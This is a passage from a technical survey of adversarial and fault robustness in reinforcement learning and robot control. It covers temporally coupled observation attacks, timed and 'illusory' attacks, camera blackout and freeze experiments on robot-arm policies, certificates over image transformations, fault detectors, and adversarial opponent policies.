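Verification takes a manageable amount of computation. He et al. needed about 3.8 minutes to verify a trajectory of roughly 90 states. At TD3's collision rate of 15 percent, 700 episodes would contain about 105 collisions and take about 44 hours to verify. At a collision rate of 4 percent, it would take about 2,600 episodes to get the same number of collisions, but an engineer could reduce the computation by verifying all the colliding episodes and only a random sample of the others.

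A second part of the study would test the effect of false readings, because the rates above come from recordings without an attack and an attacked robot may visit different states. The engineer would rerun each safe episode with the same start and random draws, attack its observations within $\varepsilon$, and record whether it now fails. Repeating this for several dozen policies that differ only in their random seed would show whether the certification rate predicts failure under attack among such policies.

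Such replays could also measure how much each missing certificate matters. For a policy with discrete actions, the engineer would return to one uncertified step, force each action that the verifier could not rule out, and let the policy continue with correct readings. A rate that weights each uncertified step by the share of forced actions that end in failure should predict outcomes better than a plain count. It would still miss failures that require several wrong actions in a row, as when the robot keeps switching between left and right.

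## Attack experiments with perturbations linked across time

The result of rerunning an episode with false readings depends on which errors the attacker may use and how well it chooses them. A norm ball limits the size of each error but lets the error reverse direction from one step to the next. Many real errors persist across steps, as when a camera mounted at a slight angle puts every obstacle too far to the left.

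### A limit on the change between errors

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define temporally coupled perturbations by two limits. If $\delta_t=\hat s_t-s_t$ is the error at step $t$, then at every step

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

The first limit is the usual norm ball, and the second keeps each error close to the previous one. Two errors in the ball never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the second limit matters only if $\bar\varepsilon < 2\varepsilon$.

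The norm ball already allows every coupled sequence, so if a verifier has proved action invariance at every step of a recorded episode, the induction covers coupled attacks too. A coupled attack can do harm only if some steps have no certificate, or if the certificates allow the action to change by up to $U$. In the second case, the harm depends on whether the small changes in action add up or cancel out.

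### Constant and alternating errors

Suppose a robot corrects one tenth of its observed sideways offset at each step:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-0.1\,\bigl(x(t)+\delta(t)\bigr).$$

The sensor error is at most 0.05 metres, so it changes each correction by at most 0.005 metres. If the error is always +0.05, the robot settles 0.05 metres to the left of its path, where the sensor reads zero and the robot stops correcting. If the error alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, each wrong correction largely cancels the last, and the robot ends up swinging about 0.0026 metres to either side of its path. The per-step bound is the same in both cases, but the constant error moves the robot 19 times as far.

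The constant error moves this robot as far as any permitted error can, reaching the drift recursion's limit of $0.005/(1-0.9)=0.05$. It also satisfies every coupling limit, even $\bar\varepsilon=0$, so knowing that errors change slowly does not improve the worst case.

The coupling limit does reduce the largest possible shift for a robot that overcorrects. If the correction factor is 1.9 instead of 0.1, each correction carries the robot to the other side of its path, and an alternating error pushes it further out every time. A constant error still shifts it by 0.05 metres, but an alternating one can shift it by up to 0.95 metres. If successive errors may differ by at most 0.01 metres, the largest possible shift is 0.14 metres. A proof that includes the dynamics could use the coupling limit to obtain this smaller bound, but a single-step certificate cannot.

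### GRAD on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, treats the agent and a coupled attacker as opponents in a game. Each side keeps a collection of policies. In every round, each side trains a new policy against a mixture of its opponent's policies and adds it to its own collection. The aim is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its policy. Liang and colleagues prove that the method reaches one if episodes have a fixed length and the number of actions is finite, but their experiments use continuous actions.

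The researchers tested GRAD on five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. The coupling limit $\bar\varepsilon$ was usually $\varepsilon/5$, and $\varepsilon/10$ in some of the simpler tasks. The attacker, PA-AD, has one part that learns which direction to push the policy's output and another that computes a false observation to push it that way. They trained a new attacker against each finished agent.

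The experiments compared GRAD with methods including PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO. PA-ATLA-PPO trains an agent and a PA-AD attacker in turn, and was run both with and without the coupling limit. WocaR-PPO trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case return and needs no attacker. Under coupled attacks on the observations, GRAD's average return was 45 percent higher than that of the strongest alternative. WocaR-PPO agents tended to fall over to one side, which is consistent with an error that keeps pushing in the same direction.

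In a further test, the researchers applied the coupling limit to the average of the last ten errors. The table shows the average returns.

| Task | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better alternative ranged from 5 percent for HalfCheetah to 36 percent for Humanoid and averaged 19 percent.

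Training against coupled errors may explain only part of this lead. GRAD agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the task, while PA-ATLA agents trained for 2 or 10 million. GRAD also did better against attackers without a coupling limit. When the attacker changed the humanoid's actions instead of its observations, GRAD's lead was 17 percent without coupling and 40 percent with it. The difference between these figures is better evidence for an effect of coupling than the 40 percent alone.

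### Why a tighter limit seemed to strengthen the attack

Liang and colleagues also varied the coupling limit. The attack worked well against WocaR-PPO with $\bar\varepsilon=0.02$. When they loosened the limit, the attack did less damage and the agent's return rose, even though the attacker had more freedom.

This cannot be true of the best possible attacks. Let $J(\bar\varepsilon)$ be the lowest expected return that any attack within the limits can cause. Raising $\bar\varepsilon$ only adds attacks, so $J(\bar\varepsilon)$ cannot rise. Unless the result is due to chance, the attackers with looser limits failed to find attacks that were available to them.

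Liang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the limit makes a strong attack easier to find because it narrows the search. An attacker that may change direction at every step has to discover that pushing steadily one way works better. The coupled attack was also allowed in the tests without coupling, so the lower of the two returns is the better estimate of the worst case there, and those tests overestimated how robust WocaR-PPO was.

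A coupled attacker has to remember its last error. This does not explain the result if the agent has no memory, because an attacker without memory can already carry out the worst attack that the norm ball allows. Against an agent with memory, a fair comparison would give both attackers memory.

Constraints can also make attacks harder to find. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which studies attacks on driving policies, reports that limiting how often an attacker may act restricts its exploration. The paper proposes a method that reuses successful past attacks instead of learning from scratch.

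*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Its attacker bases each new error on the errors and observations before it, but has no limit on the change between errors. One agent, playing the Atari game Breakout, scored about 427 points without an attack. Its score fell to 66 under PA-AD, to 41 under a simple gradient attack at every step, and to 7 under the new attacker. A researcher who had tried only PA-AD would have reported more than nine times the agent's score under the strongest attack.

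### TCRL and a growing limit

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, measure safety separately from reward. Their agents try to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low, for example by staying out of a hazardous area. The change between errors still has a limit, but the limit grows during the episode:

$$\lVert\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon_t,\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert\delta_{t-1}\rVert,$$

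with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They give the example of a light beam aimed at a car's camera that slowly gets brighter until the car steers into the oncoming lane.

It is unclear whether the errors also stay within a fixed norm ball. The attack's definition includes no such ball. In the description of the experiments, all attackers share one of radius $\varepsilon$, but in an appendix the attack projects the false observation onto a ball of growing radius $\bar\varepsilon_t$.

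Per-step certificates cover the attack if the ball is fixed, but the coupling soon stops restricting the errors. With $\alpha=0.1$ and every error of size $\varepsilon$, this happens after at most about 20 steps, when $\bar\varepsilon_t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$. If the ball grows, an attacker that always uses the largest permitted error can increase it by 10 percent per step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, so a certificate for radius $\varepsilon$ would soon no longer cover the errors.

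Xu and colleagues simulated a ball and a car, each of which had to follow a circle in one task and run between boundaries in another. Their coupled attacker, Worst-TC, is designed to reduce reward and raise cost. The MC attacker has no coupling limit and is designed only to raise cost. The table compares the average safety cost of agents trained with TCRL and agents trained against the MC attacker.

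| Task | TCRL, coupled attack | TCRL, MC attack | MC-trained, coupled attack | MC-trained, MC attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 8.58 |
| Ball, run | 1.56 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

TCRL had the lower cost under the coupled attack in every task, and the MC-trained agents had the lower cost under the MC attack. If each agent is judged by the higher of its two costs, TCRL is safer with the ball and less safe with the car. The costs varied widely between episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

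The coupled attack was also far from the worst case for TCRL. In all four tasks, the agents earned more reward under this attack than without it, for example about 900 instead of 760 when the car ran between boundaries, while their cost rose by less than 4. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the agent's cautious strategy. But the attacker would have come closer to its goal by leaving every reading unchanged, which the coupling limit always allows, because it gives cost less weight than reward.

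### Attacks that choose their moment

An attacker can also choose to perturb only the steps where errors do the most damage. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the strategically timed attack, which may change at most $\Gamma$ of the $L$ observations in an episode. There are up to $2^L$ ways to choose the steps, too many to compare, so the attacker uses a simple rule and changes an observation when the gap between the agent's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. It then computes a false image that makes the agent take its least preferred action.

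In an example from Pong, an attack at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. An attack at step 84, as the ball arrived, made the agent move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball. Across five Atari games, timed attacks on a quarter of the frames reduced the score as much as attacks on every frame.

This rule chooses moments when the agent strongly prefers one action. In *CROP*, the certified radius in Pong was also largest when the ball was close to the paddle. A timed attack may therefore target some of the steps that are easiest to certify. Certificates at those steps would block the attack as long as its errors stay within the certified radius. A better attacker would look for uncertified steps, even if the agent's preference there is weak.

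Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents towards a chosen state. Their "enchanting" attack uses a video prediction model to pick the sequence of actions predicted to end closest to the target, then alters the image so that the agent takes the first action. It repeats this at every step, and reached the target more than 70 percent of the time. The attack directly tests a claim about a whole trajectory, because the target can be an unsafe state.

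In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to cause collisions in a simulated left turn across traffic. At each step, the attacker chooses whether to attack and which action to provoke, given the number of attacks it has left. Each error is limited in size. In most of the settings they tested, more than 90 percent of episodes ended in a collision, after an average of about three attacked steps. A test that spreads random errors over the whole drive could easily miss such an attack.

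### Observation sequences that look normal

Even a slowly changing error can give itself away. If a pole is falling but the readings show it moving in a way that physics does not allow, a detector that compares successive readings can raise an alarm. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit how much an attack changes the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions:

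$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{normal}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{attacked}})\le\kappa.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how easily a statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. If $\kappa=0$, the distributions are identical, so no test of the agent's observations can do better than guessing. The researchers call this a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate it with a one-step task that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees state 1 two thirds of the time, a change it can notice over many episodes. A perfect illusory attack always shows the wrong state when the true state is 1, but only half the time when it is 2. The agent then sees each state as often as it would without an attack, and its expected return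 is 1/6.

For longer tasks, the perfect attack shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state. It then simulates how that false state would respond to the agent's actions and shows the agent the result. The agent sees a consistent episode while the real system does something else. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the agent can see a pole that it is balancing well while the real one falls.

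Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers with a size limit on each error. They penalized the difference between each false observation and the one the dynamics predict from the previous false observation. The table shows returns and the share of episodes that a detector flagged. The size limit was 0.2 on observations scaled by their largest value, except for the perfect attack, which had a limit of 1.

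| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The researchers had set the detector to flag about 3 percent of normal episodes, so it flagged illusory attacks no more often than normal episodes. In a study, ten people watched short clips of the pole and the pendulum. They judged 34 percent of the normal clips suspicious, 32 percent of those with an illusory attack and 81 percent of those with the ordinary learned attack.

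At the same size limit, the illusory attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones in all four tasks, as expected when an attack has an added constraint and both searches work well. The damage was still severe in every task, so a good detector does not replace a limit on what false readings can do.

A per-step certificate covers the illusory attacks in the third column of results if its radius is at least 0.2 in the same norm. That is a large radius. Randomized smoothing improved agents' performance under attack by 61 percent on average at a limit of 0.05, but by only 15 percent at 0.2. The perfect attack can change observations by more than any small radius, as a frozen camera can. But it requires the attacker to know the dynamics and control everything the agent observes, so one independent sensor could expose it.

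### What an attack can refute

A single attacked episode can disprove a safety claim. Suppose an engineer claims that the overcorrecting robot stays within half a metre of its path for every sequence of errors up to 0.05 metres. The alternating error carries it almost a metre away, which refutes the claim. Anyone can check this by confirming that each recorded error is within the limit and rerunning the episode with the same start and random draws.

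The same episode does not refute the claim for coupled errors. That claim is true, because the robot never strays more than 0.14 metres if successive errors can differ by at most 0.01 metres. An attack that succeeds within the coupling limit, however, also refutes the claim for the norm ball alone, because the ball permits the same errors.

For expected return, a proof and an attack bound the worst case from opposite sides:

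$$\text{proved lower bound}\;\le\;\text{worst-case return}\;\le\;\text{expected return under any permitted attack}.$$

A stronger attack can lower the right-hand side, but failed attacks cannot raise the left-hand side, however many are run. Even if a robot completes 1,000 attacked episodes without a collision, a different attacker might still cause one in every episode.

Testing with a single error size can be misleading for the same reason. Schott and colleagues trained agents on the HalfCheetah task against an attack that always used errors of one fixed size, the largest allowed. The agents' robustness did not transfer well to much larger or much smaller errors. A large norm ball contains all the smaller errors, so an agent that fails under small errors is not robust in the large ball, even if it does well when every error is as large as possible.

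## Fault experiments outside the norm ball

A camera that fails and delivers a black frame changes a white pixel by 255 grey levels. Zhang and colleagues certified their Atari agents for errors of one grey level, so this error is 255 times as large as the certificates cover. Enlarging the ball would not help, because a ball with a radius of 255 grey levels contains every possible image, and only a policy that always takes the same action could be certified. Most of the evidence about such faults therefore comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately disable or corrupt a sensor and record what the robot does.

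### Describing a fault

A certificate requires a set of possible observations, and a norm ball is one way to define it. The set can also contain everything that a given transformation can produce, such as all rotations of the true image by up to three degrees. Another definition limits how many inputs are corrupted but allows those inputs to take any value.

| Fault | What the policy receives | Most suitable description |
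|---|---|---|
| Blank | A black image | Limit on the number of bad frames or cameras |
| Frozen | The last image before the fault, repeated | Transformation that substitutes an earlier image |
| Delayed | The image from $d$ steps ago | Transformation with one parameter, $d$ |
| Stuck at a value | One reading fixed at zero, for example | Limit on the number of bad readings |
| Blurred | An image with smeared edges | Transformation with one parameter, the strength of the blur |
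| Occluded | An image with one region covered | Limit on the number of bad pixels |
| Biased | Readings that are all off by the same amount | Norm ball, if the offset is small |

The best description of a fault also depends on the sensor. If an obstacle moves at one metre per second, a frozen position reading is off by 10 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 2 metres after two seconds. Certificates with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 centimetres therefore cover only the first tenth of a second. A frozen camera image leaves the norm ball much sooner, because a bright object that moves by one pixel changes some pixels by far more than one grey level.

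A policy with one camera and no memory cannot be action-invariant to blank or frozen images and still vary its action during an episode. Every state produces the same black image in a blackout, so a policy that keeps its action during a blackout must take the same action everywhere. If the first image of an episode may replace any later one, the policy must repeat its first action throughout. The designer can only check whether the actions during the fault are safe, which depends on the dynamics. With a second sensor, the policy can be invariant and still act correctly if that sensor's readings alone are enough to choose the right action.

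### Black and frozen cameras on robot arms

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two vision-language-action policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both learned by imitation, and the researchers fine-tuned them on 1,693 recorded episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One camera films the whole scene and another sits on the arm's wrist. The researchers blacked out or froze the image from one of the two cameras, either at the start of the episode or after the gripper had closed.

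The table shows results for $\pi_{0.5}$ with faults from the start, as percentages of 150 episodes. This version of the policy also received the arm's position.

| Fault | Task success | Another object moved over 2 cm | Sustained force over 100 N | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
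| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

Success was low with every fault, but a frozen camera led to far more violent motion than a black one. With a frozen wrist camera, the arm moved in almost the same direction as it did without a fault for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 the two directions were essentially unrelated.

The steering robot from the drift calculations shows how this can happen. Its offset grows by 5 percent per step, and it corrects by a tenth of the offset it observes. If the reading freezes when the robot is 10 centimetres off its path, it keeps correcting by one centimetre per step. It gets back to its path after about 14 steps but keeps applying the same correction, and by step 50 it is 95 centimetres off on the other side.

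The timing of the fault mattered too. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 69.3 percent of episodes. Blacking out the wrist camera image at that stage made $\pi_{0.5}$ drop the object in 4.0 percent of episodes, and in 28.7 percent if the policy did not receive the arm's position.

Suh and colleagues then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with black images in 20 percent of the training samples. Blacking out the scene camera during training raised success under scene freezing from 2.7 to 53.0 percent, although the training contained no frozen images. Blacking out the wrist camera raised success under wrist freezing from 0 to 30.0 percent. But some physical failures became more common. In the version without the arm's position, wrist-blackout training reduced the share of steps with excessive joint speed under wrist freezing from 2.93 to 0.39 percent,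 while the share with contact with surrounding objects rose from 5.91 to 9.98 percent.

On a real robot arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ put a block in a bowl in all ten trials when no camera had a fault. It succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. The faults rank in the same order as in simulation, but ten trials per condition are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

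### Blank frames and brief faults

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) compares faults with deliberate attacks on simulated robot arms. The policies learned by imitation and use action chunking. In the main setting, they plan a sequence of actions at every second control step, so seven or eight overlapping plans contain an action for each step. The usual method executes a weighted average of those actions.

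In one task, the arm moves a can into a bin. It always succeeded without a fault. When two of every seven plans came from blank frames, a fault that requires no attacker or knowledge of the policy, success fell to 51 percent. A gradient attack with small errors on the same share of plans reduced success to 56 percent when strengthened until further optimization stopped helping.

Other brief faults did much less damage. Motion blur, a covered region up to 48 pixels across in an 84-pixel-wide image, and a briefly frozen camera each lowered success by at most 8 percentage points. A permanent freeze from the start had made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail almost every time. The two experiments used different policies and tasks, but duration is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the brief and permanent freezes, since an image from a few steps ago is still nearly correct.

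### Changes in the middle of a task

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran simulated tasks in 8,000 pairs to isolate the effect of a change during an episode. Both runs in a pair start in the same state and carry out the same actions until the gripper approaches an object. Something then changes in one run for the rest of the episode. The change lowered the success rates of the 14 policies, most of which learned mainly from recorded demonstrations, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 20.8 to 56.1 percent of the episodes completed without the change failed with it.

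Only some of these changes are observation faults. Moving the target or adding an obstacle changes the true state, so keeping the same action would be wrong. Among the sensor changes, noise had the most extreme effect on one policy, Fast-WAM, cutting its success rate from 43.4 to 0.3 percent. Letting policies observe more often did not remove the loss in any setting tested.

In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied fog and four types of blur partway through ten LIBERO tasks. Gaussian blur reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, another imitation-trained policy, from 71.5 to 25.0 percent, while glass blur reduced it only to 56.5 percent. For GR00T, glass blur was more harmful than Gaussian blur, reducing success from 81.5 to 40.0 percent. An engineer therefore cannot use one ranking of these faults for every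 policy.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the policy during the episode. Their method trains it towards the unexecuted part of its previous plan, which at the start of a fault is still based on a clean image. Average success under the five faults rose from 43.9 to 53.2 percent for SmolVLA and from 58.7 to 66.0 percent for GR00T. But each update changes the network, so a certificate computed before the episode no longer applies.

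### Faults in reinforcement learning agents

Imitation-trained policies may be unusually fragile because their demonstrations contain few recoveries from errors. Reinforcement learning agents practise on their own mistakes, but they also fail under sensor faults. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on five simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, then fixed one sensor at zero or at a large constant value. The performance of SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, deteriorated quickly.

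The researchers compared these agents with a controller that moves each joint in a fixed rhythm and uses no sensors, so it has action invariance for sensor errors of any size. It could not match SAC's best performance, and random pushes still disturbed it. SAC agents that trained with noise on the sensor learned to ignore that sensor, so the original agents had come to depend on a reading they did not need.

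In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) placed rectangular fault zones in a simulated maze. Inside these zones, the camera went black or the laser scanner's distances became very noisy. The camera faults fit the state-adversarial decision process, with a $B(s)$ that contains only the black image inside a camera zone and only the true image elsewhere. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, generally coped better than the simpler algorithms. Training with fault zones improved performance inside them but usually lowered it when the sensors worked.

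Agents trained to resist small pixel errors can still be vulnerable to simple image changes. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents trained with the double-DQN version of Zhang and colleagues' method and with Oikarinen and colleagues' method. Brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20, presumably in grey levels, made an agent trained this way fail completely but hardly affected an ordinary agent.

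Korkmaz's tests show that robustness to pixel errors does not reliably carry over to other changes. Korkmaz also concludes that ordinary training gives more robust policies, but not all the results support this. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees ruined every agent's performance. Blurring the screen barely lowered the score of the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, while the ordinary agent lost nearly its whole score.

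### Changing what an image means

An error can also cover only a small part of the image and still change the correct action, as when a pedestrian disappears from a driving scene. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called SHIFT that produces such images. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. The model learns from normal episodes to predict the next image from the previous four images and actions. During the attack, each step pushes the image towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal images, pulls the result back towards images that look real.

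One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and might remove a pedestrian while leaving the rest of the road unchanged. SHIFT-I continues from the false images the agent has already received, so it can show a car that has passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching it. The attacker knows the policy, its defences and the true state.

The table gives average scores when the attacker changes every image. DMBP is a defence that uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true image.

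| Task | Ordinary DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, SHIFT-O | SA-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 480 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

SHIFT can change pixels by much more than one grey level, so the −21.0 in Pong is consistent with the perfect certification rate that Zhang and colleagues measured there. In Sun and colleagues' tests, shifting the whole screen by one pixel was enough to reduce SA-DQN's Pong score to −21. DMBP scored 17.8 after the same one-pixel shift, so SHIFT is a much harder test for it.

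Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off among three goals for an attack: changing the meaning of the image, fitting what the agent has seen before, and staying close to the true scene. They argue that existing methods achieve only two of these. Small pixel errors fit the history and stay close to the true scene but rarely change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true scene, but its images do not fit the history, for example when a pedestrian vanishes between two of them. SHIFT-I produces images that fit the history it has invented but drift away from the true scene.

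They call the trade-off fundamental, but their evidence is comparisons of existing attacks, which leaves open whether a better attack exists. All three properties are sometimes compatible. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, for example, an image of the empty road fits everything the agent has seen so far, differs from the true scene only where the pedestrian stands, and changes the correct action. The trade-off would return a little later, once the pedestrian should be in full view.

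### Certificates over transformations

The induction for whole episodes does not depend on the shape of the norm ball. If a verifier proves that, at every state of a recorded episode, the action stays the same for every image in some other set, then a run with faulty images from that set is also identical to the recording. For example, the set could contain all rotations of the true image by up to three degrees, and the angle could change at every step.

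Brightness and contrast changes are convenient to verify because they turn each pixel value $s_{ij}$ into $\alpha s_{ij}+\beta$, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the whole image. For a fixed image, the verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer whose only inputs are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It then has to bound a network with two uncertain inputs instead of 7,056, one for each pixel in an 84-by-84 image. This makes it practical to divide the range of brightness and contrast into many small pieces and compute tight bounds for each.

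When an image is rotated, each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones, with weights that depend on the angle. A verifier can split the range from −3 to 3 degrees into 600 intervals of 0.01 degrees and bound each pixel over each interval. Ordinary bound propagation then carries these bounds through the network to its outputs. If all 600 checks succeed, the certificate covers every angle in the range, including those that testing 600 separate angles would miss.

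Such a certificate covers only the transformations its designer has specified. A proof for rotations does not cover an image that is both rotated and blurred, or one from which a pedestrian has disappeared. Like any proof that the action stays the same, the certificate also does not show whether the original action was safe.

### Tolerating a limited number of bad inputs

When a fault can produce any value, limiting the number of bad inputs works better than limiting their size. Jiang replaces the average of the overlapping plans with their median, computed separately for each action coordinate. Suppose three good plans propose steering angles of −2, 0 and 1 degrees and two bad ones propose 30. The average is 11.8 degrees, but the median is 1. If fewer than half of the plans are bad, the median lies between the lowest and highest good values, because there are too few bad plans to fill the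 middle position and every position on one side of it.

Measurements matched this proof. In 53,704 steps where some plans were bad, but fewer than half, the median never left the range of the good plans, while the average left it in 81 to 93 percent of cases. With blank frames in two of every seven plans, the median raised success in the can task from 51 to 69 percent.

The chosen action can be unsafe even when the guarantee holds. If two good plans steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and two steer 20 degrees right, one bad plan that steers straight ahead becomes the median, and the agent drives into the obstacle.

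Errors within the permitted range can also add up. In a task where the arm fits a nut onto a peg, Jiang let an attacker freely choose the contents of three in every seven plans. The arm succeeded 83.5 percent of the time when the attacker moved the median as far as possible at each step, but only 65.0 percent when the attacker kept pushing the median in the same direction. The drift recursion allows errors to accumulate in the same way.

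A permanent fault soon affects every plan, leaving no unaffected majority. A patch fixed in the scene had this effect. The median and the average each succeeded in about 19 percent of 200 episodes, and their totals differed by one episode.

Other methods for tolerating faults count bad pixels or sensors instead of bad plans. Jiang describes certificates that run an image classifier on copies of an image with different regions masked and compare the answers. If one mask covers the whole patch of bad pixels, that copy is clean. Jiang did not test these certificates because they multiply how many times the network runs, which takes a lot of computation for policies that already need many passes to produce one plan.

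### Detecting the fault

An agent may cope with a bad sensor if it can tell which one is bad. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3's model of the environment to identify bad sensors. Before each observation, the model predicts a distribution over the agent's next internal state, then estimates that distribution again from the new readings. The method measures how much the two distributions differ and drops the sensors that make the difference large. In simulated driving tasks with glare, covered cameras, delays and other faults, it preserved performance better than the methods it was compared with. At least one sensor always worked in these tests, so they do not cover a single cause that disables every sensor.

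In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) also found that a clean second sensor helps. Their navigation agents collided more often when the camera was blurred or cracked, but their performance fell less if they had a working depth sensor.

A detector that measures disagreement between overlapping plans cannot detect a fault that adds the same error to every plan, because the differences between the plans stay the same however large the error is. Jiang tested two published detectors of this type on the patch attack. Task success fell to 4 percent under the attack, but one detector never raised an alarm and the other raised one in 2 percent of episodes.

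Two detectors that compare successive images also missed both versions of the SHIFT attack when Sun and colleagues tested them in Freeway. A third detector, built to recognise images from diffusion models, flagged about 98 percent of ordinary generated images in Pong but only 3 to 4 percent of those generated by SHIFT.

The robot also needs a way to act after a fault is detected. Suh and colleagues replaced the internal signals from a failed camera with their average over normal training images. When the scene camera was black, this raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of episodes in which it disturbed other objects rose from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. If the agent has memory, a fault can also affect its actions after the sensor has recovered.

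### What a fault test can prove

A blank image has no free parameters, so for one start and one set of random draws, an engineer can simulate every unbroken blackout. A 100-step episode has 5,050 of them, one for each choice of first and last step. If the simulated robot stays safe in all of them, this proves that it is safe under any unbroken blackout for that start, those draws and that simulator. If the camera may go black and recover any number of times, there are $2^{100}$ patterns, too many to simulate.

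Published tests cover far fewer cases. Suh and colleagues used two starting times for each fault, and *LIBERO-MAX* used two settings for each type of change. For camera shifts, switching between the two settings changed the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 35.6 percentage points, and a third setting could be worse than both.

Because starting states and random draws vary between episodes, a robot with a small collision rate can complete many test episodes without a crash. A result for one fault also does not show what would happen if the camera froze ten steps earlier.

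## Opponents that attack through legal moves

An agent can also fail when all its sensors work. Suppose a robot goalkeeper watches which way a kicker's hips point and dives to that side. Most kickers shoot where their hips point, so the robot saves most shots. But a kicker who turns their hips 20 degrees to the left and shoots to the right scores every time. The robot reads the hip angle correctly on every kick, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 degrees a verifier can certify each of these failed dives by proving that no permitted error would have changed it.

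An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make a particular agent fail like this, by its ordinary actions in a shared environment.

### Why the observation error is zero

In a two-player Markov game, both agents act at every step and the next state depends on both actions. Let $\pi$ be the policy of the victim, the agent under attack, and $\mu$ the policy of its opponent. If $T(s'\mid s,a,o)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ when the victim takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $o$, the victim faces the transition probabilities

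$$P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_o\mu(o\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,o).$$

A new opponent therefore means new dynamics, as in a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set has one member for each possible opponent.

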